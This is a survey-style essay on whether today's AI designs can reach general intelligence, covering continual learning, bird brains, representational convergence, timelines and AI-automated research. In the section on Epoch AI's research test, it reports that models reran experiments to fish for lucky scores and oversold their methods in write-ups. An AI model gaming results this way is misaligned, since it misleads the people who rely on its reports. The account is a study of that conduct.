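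Javed agrees that this is continual learning but considers it inefficient, because Cursor pools data from many users for each update. Someone who wants to teach the model a personal habit has to compete with everyone else's data. Updating from one person's experience would bring back catastrophic forgetting.

Notes can serve one user without that risk. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) had a model with frozen weights keep a growing list of lessons from its own successes and failures, and reported results 10.6% better than strong alternatives on agent tasks. *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes, but does not test, training models to write such notes well. The training would reward notes that help with later tasks, penalise long ones, and include unrelated tasks so that the model learns when to ignore its notes.

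These gains come from one update or one set of tasks, not from months in a job. Parth Asawa, a doctoral student at Berkeley, complained in a conference talk that people discuss how smart agents are but not how much they learn. There are few good measurements of agents doing the same work for several weeks, so nobody knows whether agents with notes keep improving as a new employee would or level off after a few days.

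### How much experience a learner needs

A system could learn continually and still learn too slowly to be useful. If an employee needs five corrections to change a habit, a machine that needs a hundred times as many would have to make the mistake 500 times. To learn language, machines need at least ten thousand times as many examples as people do.

Better training can close part of this gap. In the BabyLM challenge of 2023, researchers trained language models on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child might encounter. The organisers reported that the winning design, a modified transformer, did better on the challenge's tests than models trained on trillions of words. The tests covered grammar and fairly simple language tasks, so the result doesn't show that such a model could do a job.

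The comparison also depends on when we start counting experience. Astra needed little experience of each new ARC-AGI-3 game, but only after an enormous amount of training. People have a head start from evolution, but it can't contain much detailed knowledge. The human genome has about 3 billion letters and would fit in 750 megabytes, while a trillion-parameter network takes up 2 terabytes at 16 bits per weight. Evolution more likely supplied a good way of learning and some useful biases.

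Sutton told Patel that nothing in ordinary training makes a network generalise well, and that researchers adjust their designs until it happens to. This is probably the best reason to expect a much more efficient learner than today's networks. But Goldblum and colleagues found that very different networks favour simple patterns, which suggests that Sutton's claim is too strong. Even if he is right, inefficiency makes today's designs expensive but doesn't make general AI impossible with them.

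### Is periodic retraining enough?

The big world hypothesis supports the functional requirement that a system that does nearly any job be able to learn and retain things that can't be in its training data, such as next year's software and a particular client's habits. A definition of general AI based only on separate test questions wouldn't require this ability.

The case for an architectural requirement is much weaker. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* points out that a whole system can learn continually even if the language model inside it doesn't. Notes can hold facts and instructions, while regular retraining can turn experience into skill. One commenter on Byrnes's post argued that a series of models already learns from consequences in this way, because a company sees what went wrong with one version and trains the next accordingly. The case would be stronger if agents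 with good notes and regular retraining stopped improving at jobs where people keep improving, or if a learner like OaK succeeded where those agents fail.

Retraining a shared model works poorly for private knowledge, because a company can't put one customer's secrets into a network that everybody uses. Storing a separate copy of a trillion-parameter network for each of a million customers would take about 2 million terabytes. An add-on with a thousandth as many parameters would need only 2 gigabytes per customer, which is affordable, but training a small add-on caused Lin and colleagues' model to lose 71% of its score on old questions.

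## Do brains and networks of different design converge on the same solutions?

Animals learn throughout their lives, and their brains are not all built alike. If flexible intelligence needed one particular design, all clever animals should share it. Researchers can also check whether artificial networks with different designs represent the same things in the same way after training.

### Ravens without a neocortex

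Mammals rely on the neocortex, a sheet of neurons in six layers, for much of their perception and planning. The corresponding part of a bird's brain, the pallium, consists mostly of clusters of neurons with no obvious layers. Birds and mammals last shared an ancestor about 300 million years ago. According to Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025), neuroanatomists a century ago took the missing layers as a sign that birds act largely by reflex. This early claim that intelligence requires a certain architecture now looks wrong.

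One test of self-control uses a tube with food in the middle. An animal first learns to reach the food through the open ends of an opaque tube. It then gets a transparent tube and must resist pecking or grabbing straight at the food. In a study described in *Bird brains* (Chappell, 2016), ravens did as well as chimpanzees, whose brains are more than 25 times as large, and jackdaws did better than capuchin monkeys. Chappell warns that this is a single task, and that some birds, though none in the crow family, improved with practice, perhaps because they were getting used to transparent objects.

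Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020), in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, tested eight hand-raised ravens on a much broader set of tasks, adapted from one for apes. Nine were physical, such as choosing the larger quantity or using a sound to find food, and six were social, such as following a person's gaze. The young ravens performed much like adult chimpanzees and orangutans on quantities, causes and the social tasks, but worse on spatial ones. The sample was small, and some of the tasks test only a basic form of the skill they are named after. Following a gaze, for example, is much simpler than understanding what someone else believes.

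Birds make up for their small brains by packing neurons tightly. Olkowicz and colleagues counted the neurons in parrot and songbird brains in 2016 and found about twice as many as in primate brains of the same mass, with an unusually large share in the forebrain. A raven has roughly 1.2 billion neurons in its pallium, a fraction of the number in a chimpanzee's cortex, so neuron counts explain only part of the ravens' success.

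No raven or ape comes close to general intelligence in the sense used for AI. The comparison shows that two differently arranged brains can reach roughly the level of an ape, but it doesn't show whether a bird-like brain could do algebra.

### Did birds need the same circuit after all?

The bird brain may be more like the mammalian brain than it looks. In 2020 Stacho and colleagues used polarised light to trace the direction of nerve fibres through the pallium. They found fibres running at right angles to each other, forming layers and columns, with a small circuit that repeats throughout, much as in the neocortex. Someone who thinks intelligence needs a cortical circuit could therefore argue that birds have one too.

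However, *Conscious birds*, a review, points out that this pattern is restricted to the sensory areas. *The conscious crow* likewise notes that the pattern is missing from the region crows use to apply rules and make decisions, which is the region most like our prefrontal cortex. That region does resemble the mammalian arrangement at a larger scale, because it is a hub that connects many specialised regions. But airlines and computer networks have hubs too, so requiring a hub would rule out very few designs.

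In the 1960s Harvey Karten proposed that the sensory circuits of birds and mammals are alike because both inherited them from their common ancestor. Papers published in *Science* in 2025 count against this. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues found that the neurons of these circuits form in different places and at different times in bird and mammal embryos. Zaremba and colleagues compared the genes active in each type of cell. According to the University of the Basque Country's *Birds have developed complex brains independently from mammals*, birds kept most of the inhibitory neurons found in other vertebrates, but their excitatory neurons, which carry signals through the pallium, evolved in their own way. A third paper's results were more mixed, since it found that some excitatory neurons in birds resemble those in the deep layers of the neocortex.

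Separate evolution shows that evolution can build a clever brain from different cells by a different route. It also makes the similar sensory circuits more informative. If both groups had inherited the circuit, we would know only that neither had lost it. The fact that it evolved twice suggests that it is a good way to process sensations, though two cases are too few to show that it is the only way. The reeler mouse, a mutant whose cortical layers are badly disordered, still has a cortex that works fairly well, which suggests that the connections between neurons matter more than their neat arrangement.

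Octopuses would be a better test, since their line split from ours more than 500 million years ago, before either had a complex brain. They have about 500 million neurons, most of them in the arms. They can open jars, learn to tell shapes apart and carry coconut shells to hide in. But most of this evidence comes from testing a few animals on a single task, and researchers have disputed a well-known report that octopuses learn by watching each other. Octopuses are decent evidence that a very different nervous system can support flexible behaviour, but weak evidence that it can do as much as an ape's.

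### One algorithm for every sense

The neocortex looks much the same everywhere, whether an area deals with sight, sound or touch. In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that every area performs the same basic operation, and that areas do different jobs because they have different inputs and outputs.

Experiments on ferrets support this. Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT operated on newborn ferrets so that fibres from the eyes grew into the pathway that normally carries sound to the auditory cortex. Cells in the auditory cortex then began responding to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do. In a later experiment, published in 2000, the researchers rewired only one side of the brain. They trained the ferrets to go to one spout when they heard a sound and to another when a light appeared where the normal half of the brain could detect it. When the light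 appeared where only the rewired half could detect it, the ferrets still went to the spout for light, so they apparently experienced it as something seen.

The rewired cortex had a less orderly map of angles than normal visual cortex, and the ferrets' vision was less sharp, so some of the differences between cortical areas are probably there from the start. The cortex is also only part of the brain. The cerebellum contains about four fifths of the human brain's neurons and has a quite different circuit.

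If Mountcastle was roughly right, a general learner doesn't need a separately designed module for each sense. This fits the transformer's success with text, images and sound. It doesn't follow that the learner has to use the neocortex's algorithm.

### When do two designs really differ?

Philosophers have argued about this since 1967, when Hilary Putnam objected to the theory that pain is a particular physical state of the brain. If it were, every creature that feels pain, including reptiles and octopuses, would need that same state, which he thought very unlikely. He concluded that a state counts as pain because of the role it plays, such as responding to injury and causing avoidance. Many physical systems could play that role, an idea called multiple realisability. Applied to AI, this idea suggests that many architectures could produce general intelligence.

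Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro object that many supposed examples of multiple realisability are superficial. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one are made of different materials but pull the cork in the same way. A device that pumps air into the bottle until the cork pops out does the same job by a different method, so it is a better example. By this standard the ferrets are a poor example, because their auditory cortex came to process visual input by becoming more like visual cortex.

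Birds are a harder case. *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness* lists differences in their wiring that could affect how the circuit works. For instance, some of the neurons that receive sensory input also connect directly to the striatum, a region involved in choosing movements. That is more than a difference in material, but nobody has shown that it changes the method a crow uses to solve a problem.

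The corkscrew standard is also useful for artificial networks. Two transformers of different sizes share a basic design, like the steel and aluminium corkscrews. A transformer and a recurrent network keep track of the past in different ways, so if they arrive at the same solution, that is stronger evidence that different designs converge.

### How to measure whether two networks are alike

Researchers compare two networks by looking at how each one relates inputs to one another. They can't compare the numbers inside the networks directly, because the vectors may have different lengths and the fifth number in one may have nothing to do with the fifth number in the other.

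Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, mostly used a measure based on nearest neighbours. Take 1,024 pictures with captions. For a picture of a red bus, find the ten pictures that a vision network represents most similarly. Then find the ten captions that a language network represents as most similar to the bus's caption. If three of the ten belong to the same pictures, the score for the bus is 0.3. The overall score is the average over all the pictures:

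score = (1/*n*) Σ |*A*(*i*) ∩ *B*(*i*)| / *k*

Here *A*(*i*) and *B*(*i*) are the two sets of neighbours of item *i*, *k* is the size of each set and *n* is the number of items. Identical arrangements score 1, and unrelated ones score about 10/1,023, or 0.01. Another common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all pairs of items, so it is more sensitive to the overall arrangement.

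Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision networks with different architectures, training goals and data. The networks that did well on the widest range of tasks represented images most similarly, while weaker networks varied more. The better a language model was, the more its representations resembled those of vision networks, even though the language models were trained only on text. The researchers proposed the "Platonic representation hypothesis", that networks are converging on one statistical model of reality. But the highest similarity between language and vision models was only about 0.16 out of a possible 1, and the researchers left open whether that counts as strong.

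### How data alone could make networks agree

Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons for convergence. The more tasks a network has to do, the fewer ways of representing the world will work for all of them. Larger networks are more likely to be able to represent the best of these. Networks also tend to learn simple solutions, which narrows the choice further.

They also work through an idealised case. Suppose a network sees pairs of things and has to learn which ones really occurred together and which were paired at random. For the best possible network, the similarity between things *a* and *b* is, up to a constant,

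similarity(*a*, *b*) = log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*)·*P*(*b*))]

If red things appear in 10% of scenes and fire engines in 1%, they would appear together in 0.1% of scenes by chance. If they actually appear together in 0.8%, the ratio is 8, and the network should give them similar vectors. The ratio depends only on the data, and the training goal, not the architecture, determines that the network should learn it. Any design that can represent these similarities, and can be trained to find them, learns the same ones.

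The same reasoning could apply to text and pictures, since both can represent the same objects, such as fire engines. Huh and colleagues compared a layout of colours calculated from how often colours occur together in photographs with one taken from a language model. The two layouts were roughly the same, and both resembled human judgments of which colours look alike. But the proof assumes that every view of the world contains the same information. Real captions leave out most of what is in a picture, and no picture can express "I believe in the freedom of speech".

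### What later studies found

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some of the apparent convergence came from how similarity was measured. Longer vectors can get higher CKA scores even if they are random and unrelated. Deeper networks also have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best pair. To correct for this, they shuffled which caption went with which picture and adjusted the scores for the similarity that remained by chance. The correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA agreement with vision networks then fell from 0.86 to 0.45. When agreement was measured by nearest neighbours instead, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which things are close to each other but not on the overall arrangement. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato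 to Aristotle*, reply that correcting the best-matching pair of layers could itself produce this fall, so whether networks converge on the overall arrangement remains an open question.

The agreement about neighbours is also coarser than it seemed. In a set of only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbours of a car may be other vehicles because the set contains nothing closer. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues enlarged the set to 15 million in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), the agreement score between a vision network and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The vision network's nearest neighbours for a car were now cars in the same pose, while the language model's were captions about the same make of car. Pairs of networks with the same kind of input still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets. Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models that do better on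 reasoning tests no longer agree more with vision networks.

This is a serious problem for the idea that text and pictures lead networks to the same model of reality. It is weaker evidence about architecture, because the networks that differed were trained on different kinds of data. To isolate the effect of architecture, researchers have to compare different designs trained on the same kind of data.

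### Different designs with the same input

*Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (Mahner, Roth and colleagues, 2026) compared 162 vision networks, including convolutional networks, transformers and MLP-Mixers. The study reduced each network's representation of 22,248 photographs to 50 dimensions, such as how animal-like or food-like an object is, and measured how consistently each dimension appeared in the other networks. Among 64 networks trained for the same task on the same images, architecture had no statistically significant effect on this consistency, but the group included only six Mixers and three hybrids, so the test could have missed a modest effect. The training task did matter in another comparison, where networks trained to name objects or scenes had more widely shared dimensions than networks trained on simpler visual tasks. *Objective drives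 the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) also found that the training goal was crucial.

Convergence was far from complete, though. The most widely shared dimension scored 0.54, while repeated runs of the same network typically reached 0.84. Dimensions found in only one network also affected how that network arranged the photographs about as much as shared dimensions did.

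Brains also seem to use the dimensions that networks share. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, compared vision networks with brain scans of eight people looking at photographs. Most dimensions were specific to one network, but keeping fewer than ten of the most widely shared ones preserved nearly all of a network's resemblance to human visual cortex. This makes it less likely that the networks agree only because engineers copy each other's designs.

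Language models of different designs are also alike in some ways and different in others. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) compared transformers with Mamba, a recurrent design. The transformers' vectors varied mostly along a single direction, while Mamba's spread out more evenly. Yet largely the same words in context were close to each other in both designs. A transformer already matched Mamba in this respect after about 4% of its training.

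### When similar features hide a different ability

Two networks can share a pattern without sharing the ability it seems to indicate. In *Convergent Evolution* (2026), Fu, Zhou and colleagues studied how language models represent the numbers from 0 to 999. In every model they examined, the vectors contained patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, which looks like knowledge of last digits and of odd and even. To test this, they trained a simple classifier to predict each number's last digit from its vector in three networks, each with about 300 million parameters and trained on the same text. They scored the results on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

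| Source of the representation | Repeating pattern | Last digit from a simple classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | yes | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet (recurrent) | yes | 78 |
| LSTM (older recurrent) | yes | about 0 |
| How often each number occurs in the text | yes | about 0 |

As the last row shows, the pattern is already in the word counts, because people write round numbers more often than others. A network can therefore learn it without organising numbers in a useful way. The pattern at intervals of ten was even stronger in the LSTM than in the transformer, but large variations among numbers with the same last digit obscured it.

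Only one small part of the architecture mattered here. When Fu and colleagues gave the LSTM residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, the classifier no longer failed. The transformer and Gated DeltaNet both succeeded, so this ability required neither attention nor recurrence, but it did depend on residual connections, which nearly all modern networks have. Studies that compare only modern networks can't detect this kind of requirement, because all the networks meet it.

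Shared design can also create similarity that has nothing to do with learning about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models had an average CKA similarity of 0.864 with each other, compared with 0.612 after training. Gröger and colleagues found that CKA scores are inflated, so the exact numbers may be unreliable. But a high score between two trained transformers isn't enough to show that they have learned the same things about the world. The paper also argues that models can represent a question in similar ways and then reason about it differently, much as different mammals have similar early visual areas but behave very differently.

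Huh and colleagues claim only that scale is sufficient for convergence, and add that some methods converge much more efficiently than others. The LSTM has a smaller scaling exponent, so it might never reach the common solution with any practical amount of compute.

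## If an ingredient is missing, how far off does that put general AI?

If today's systems lack something essential, such as continual learning, a better world model or an idea that nobody has had yet, that puts general AI far off only if the missing part will take a long time to find and develop. Past waits have varied enormously. Researchers took more than a decade after *Perceptrons* to adopt a practical way of training hidden layers, but OpenAI's scores on ARC-AGI-1 jumped within 2024, once the company had trained a model to reason at length.

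### What researchers thought in 2025

In a widely reported survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, 76% of those who answered a question about AGI thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce it. The survey had 475 respondents, 67% of them academics and 19% from companies, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025) describes how a panel of 24 experienced researchers surveyed the field as part of a report they worked on between summer 2024 and spring 2025.

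Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* treated this as a verdict on large language models, but the question covered all current approaches. "Dead end" is also much stronger than what people agreed to. The question didn't mention dates, and someone can doubt that scaling will be enough while still expecting a missing piece to be found within a few years.

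The 76% may also be a share of far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer. AAAI (2025) reports that only 31% answered the questions on embodied AI, and warns that this group was self-selected. If a similar share answered the questions on AGI, the 76% would be about 110 people.

The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists the weaknesses the panel saw, including long-term planning, continual learning, memory for past events and causal reasoning. Part of that list is already outdated. GPT-6 Astra has since planned its way through unfamiliar games in fewer actions than most people need, but continual learning is still a weakness.

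Other surveys asked different questions, so it is hard to say how far opinion has moved. *When AI starts writing itself*, from the news site Transformer, reports that in 2023 almost 3,000 AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2047. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. That suggests many of them no longer think powerful AI is remote, though they could also be worried about existing systems. Doubts about scaling persist too. Stanford's AI100 report says that scaling is hitting limits, according to *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026).

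### Does the wait ahead resemble the wait behind?

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) accepts for the sake of argument that language models will never become AGI, and asks how big the missing idea is. The last idea as big as the transformer came nine years ago. If the missing idea is that big, Alexander estimates the wait using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. This gives a median wait of nine years and a 25% chance that the idea arrives within three. Alexander points out that people who expect language models alone to suffice also think general AI is about three years away.

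The numbers follow from one assumption, that the present is a random moment in the gap between the last big idea and the next. Let *f* be the fraction of the gap that has already passed, equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Nine years have passed, so the whole gap is 9/*f* years and the remaining wait is 9/*f* − 9. This wait is at most *t* years whenever *f* is at least 9/(*t* + 9), so

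P(arrival within *t*) = 1 − 9/(*t* + 9) = *t*/(*t* + 9)

The formula gives 3/12, or 25%, when *t* is 3, and 50% when *t* is 9. It also gives a 10% chance that the wait exceeds 81 years.

The answer depends heavily on which past idea we choose for comparison. Alexander uses the transformer and modern deep learning, but the same list of landmarks offers others:

| Last idea of the required size | Years since then | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
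|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years |

Someone who thinks the field took a wrong turn before deep learning would therefore get a much longer wait from the same rule.

The rule also uses only one data point, the time since the last idea, and ignores the earlier gaps. Two of the landmarks, deep learning and the transformer, arrived in the 59 years after the multi-layer perceptron. If ideas of that size arrived at random at that average rate, the chance of seeing another would reach 25% after about eight and a half years and 50% after about twenty. Alexander argues that in most fields, growth in the number of researchers roughly cancels out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. AI research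 has grown unusually fast, so Alexander regards the Lindy estimate as an upper bound on the wait. Correcting for this growth seems reasonable, but nobody knows how large the correction should be.

A more serious problem is that the next big idea may not be enough. The transformer was a big idea, but sceptics think it left general AI out of reach. If the next idea has an even chance of being enough, the 25% falls to about 12%, or slightly more if two such ideas could arrive within three years.

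The missing idea could also exist already. Few people in 2017 could have known how much the transformer would matter, since its advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. The importance of a current design such as Titans or OaK might be just as hard to see today. If so, the wait is for somebody to recognise the idea and scale it up, and Lindy's law is the wrong way to estimate how long that will take.

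Alexander expects the scaling to be quick. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but companies spent most of that time building up computing power that they now have. Alexander also predicts that if language models stop improving, companies will spend a few confused months trying the alternatives they already have, and then scaling will resume where it left off. This assumes that one of the alternatives works and runs well on chips and software that engineers have spent years adapting to transformers. MiniMax's return to full attention shows that even a fairly small change can fail to run well on them.

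### A late arrival that advances fast

Steven Byrnes also thinks an ingredient is missing. In 2025 he wrote that language models would never scale to superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field, but he expected a different, brain-like method to get there in "probably 5 to 25 years". He thought the new method would go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent in two years at most, and perhaps within a single training run, a scenario sometimes called "foom".

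He argues from the human cortex, which he considers a fairly uniform learning algorithm. The instructions for building it have to fit in a genome of about 25,000 genes, along with those for the rest of the body, so he infers that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core". He guesses that once researchers find it, one gaming graphics card could train a system to human level, using a thousandth of the compute that companies used for language models in 2022.

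Language models became useful early because they start by imitating human writing. Byrnes, who doubts that imitation can produce a continual learner, expects a brain-like system to start from nothing, as AlphaZero did. It would do little of interest until it could understand things for itself, and by then most of the research would be over. He puts the remaining work at 0 to 30 person-years. If he is right, the poor results of brain-like systems today are very weak evidence of how far away general AI is.

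Critics replied that any new method will have weak early versions, which developers could combine with language models, spreading the change over a longer period. One critic estimated that an AlphaZero-like system needs 30 to 300 times more compute to get from a skilled human level to far above the best human. That matters little if Byrnes is right about the gaming card, because a company could rent 300 of them cheaply. But if the first version needs the largest data centre in the world, nobody can quickly multiply its compute by 300. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on the compute estimate, which Byrnes based on his view of what the brain computes and did not defend in detail there.

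Another critic argued that evolution improves things in small steps, so the brain's algorithm must consist of many parts that were each useful when they appeared. Someone else answered that engineers developed the steam engine in small steps too, but a person who copies a finished one piece by piece may find that nothing works until the last piece is in place. That is a good reply if researchers copy the brain, but it is less convincing if they invent their own method by trial and error, as they did with the transformer.

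Atari agents give a little evidence about learners that don't imitate people. Between 2019 and 2021, the best agents with a learned model went from far below a human tester's level to slightly above it. That is fast, but the weak early versions were described in published papers. Playing Atari games also takes a far narrower range of abilities than Byrnes has in mind.

Byrnes had to explain why nobody has already found such a powerful method. One of his examples was the Riemann hypothesis, which had stayed unsolved despite a million-dollar prize. Braverman (2026) mentions in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* that AI has since proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. This doesn't refute Byrnes's explanation, but it casts doubt on his prediction that language models will remain research aids comparable to search engines and programming tools.

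### Could AI find the missing ingredient?

If AI can do the research, the time past discoveries took may be a poor guide to how long the next one will take. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested whether AI can do research by asking GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

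On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method slowed training considerably. At similar running times it achieved only 15%, apparently by copying older techniques. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until one scored better by chance, and Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Their write-ups made the methods sound newer and more useful than they were.

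Knowing about an existing method helped the models less than one might expect. GPT-6 Astra had probably seen the SDPO paper in training and got the best score by partly rebuilding the method, but it still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Owen and Bye conclude that both coming up with ideas and implementing them are bottlenecks.

This was only one task, and it was hard. Many human researchers with the same budget would probably also fail to invent a method that works as well as SDPO. But SDPO is a much smaller advance than the transformer, so a model that can't match it seems unlikely to find a missing ingredient as big as the transformer without help.

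AI does much better when the goal is a number it can keep improving. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had models try to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, starting from 3,290 steps. The human record was 2,600. Fable 5 reached 2,726, which closed 82% of the gap, but no model produced a fundamentally new method. People have made the deeper contributions to a related contest. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* gives the example of Muon, a new way of updating a network's weights that cut training time by 21%. Anthropic says Claude can handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. A missing ingredient might be one of those major shifts, which would leave it to people to find.

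However, these abilities are changing quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. A failure by mid-2026 models is therefore weak evidence about what 2028 models will be able to do.

### Patel and Erdil

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) writes that earlier in the year he thought superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. By November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his mind. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

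Patel concedes that AI has mostly solved well-defined problems and has not opened up new fields. He thinks this matters less in AI research, where companies care whether a method works and can measure that. He also cites the researcher Sholto Douglas, who argues that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier because the main ideas already existed. A persistent AI that knew the whole literature might have put them together.

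The argument is stronger for some missing ingredients than for others. Researchers can easily measure prediction error, so AI could test thousands of designs against it, though Allen-Zhu's results show that a model with low error can still have poor recall. Researchers have few good ways to measure whether an agent keeps improving over months in a job, so AI would have less to guide its search for a continual learner. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, suggests measures that don't assume a particular design, such as how fast a system masters a video game it has never seen. The proposal is sensible, but GPT-6 Astra mastered the ARC-AGI-3 games without becoming a continual learner.

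Patel also reports that a study he funded found that better data contributed more to progress in pretraining between 2019 and 2026 than better architectures did. If so, the next improvement may not need a new architecture. But the period the study covers starts two years after the transformer appeared, so it leaves out the kind of advance that people who believe in a missing ingredient are waiting for.

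Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more cautious. In a conversation that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. The other guest, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, put the chance of such an explosion above 50%.

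They disagree mainly about whether AI can keep improving itself with a fixed supply of chips and data. If it can, each improved system finds further improvements faster, and a decade of progress might take six months. Erdil doesn't think the evidence is strong enough to expect that. There is some evidence of a smaller speed-up. According to Patel, the evaluation group METR found that Anthropic was progressing twice as fast on well-scoped tasks as a year earlier, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. If research on big new ideas sped up as much, Alexander's median wait would fall from nine years to four and a half. But the search for a missing ingredient is hardly a well-scoped task like those METR's figure covers.

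Some of the predictions will be testable soon. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil expects that by then AI will be able to beat any game on the large online game store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.
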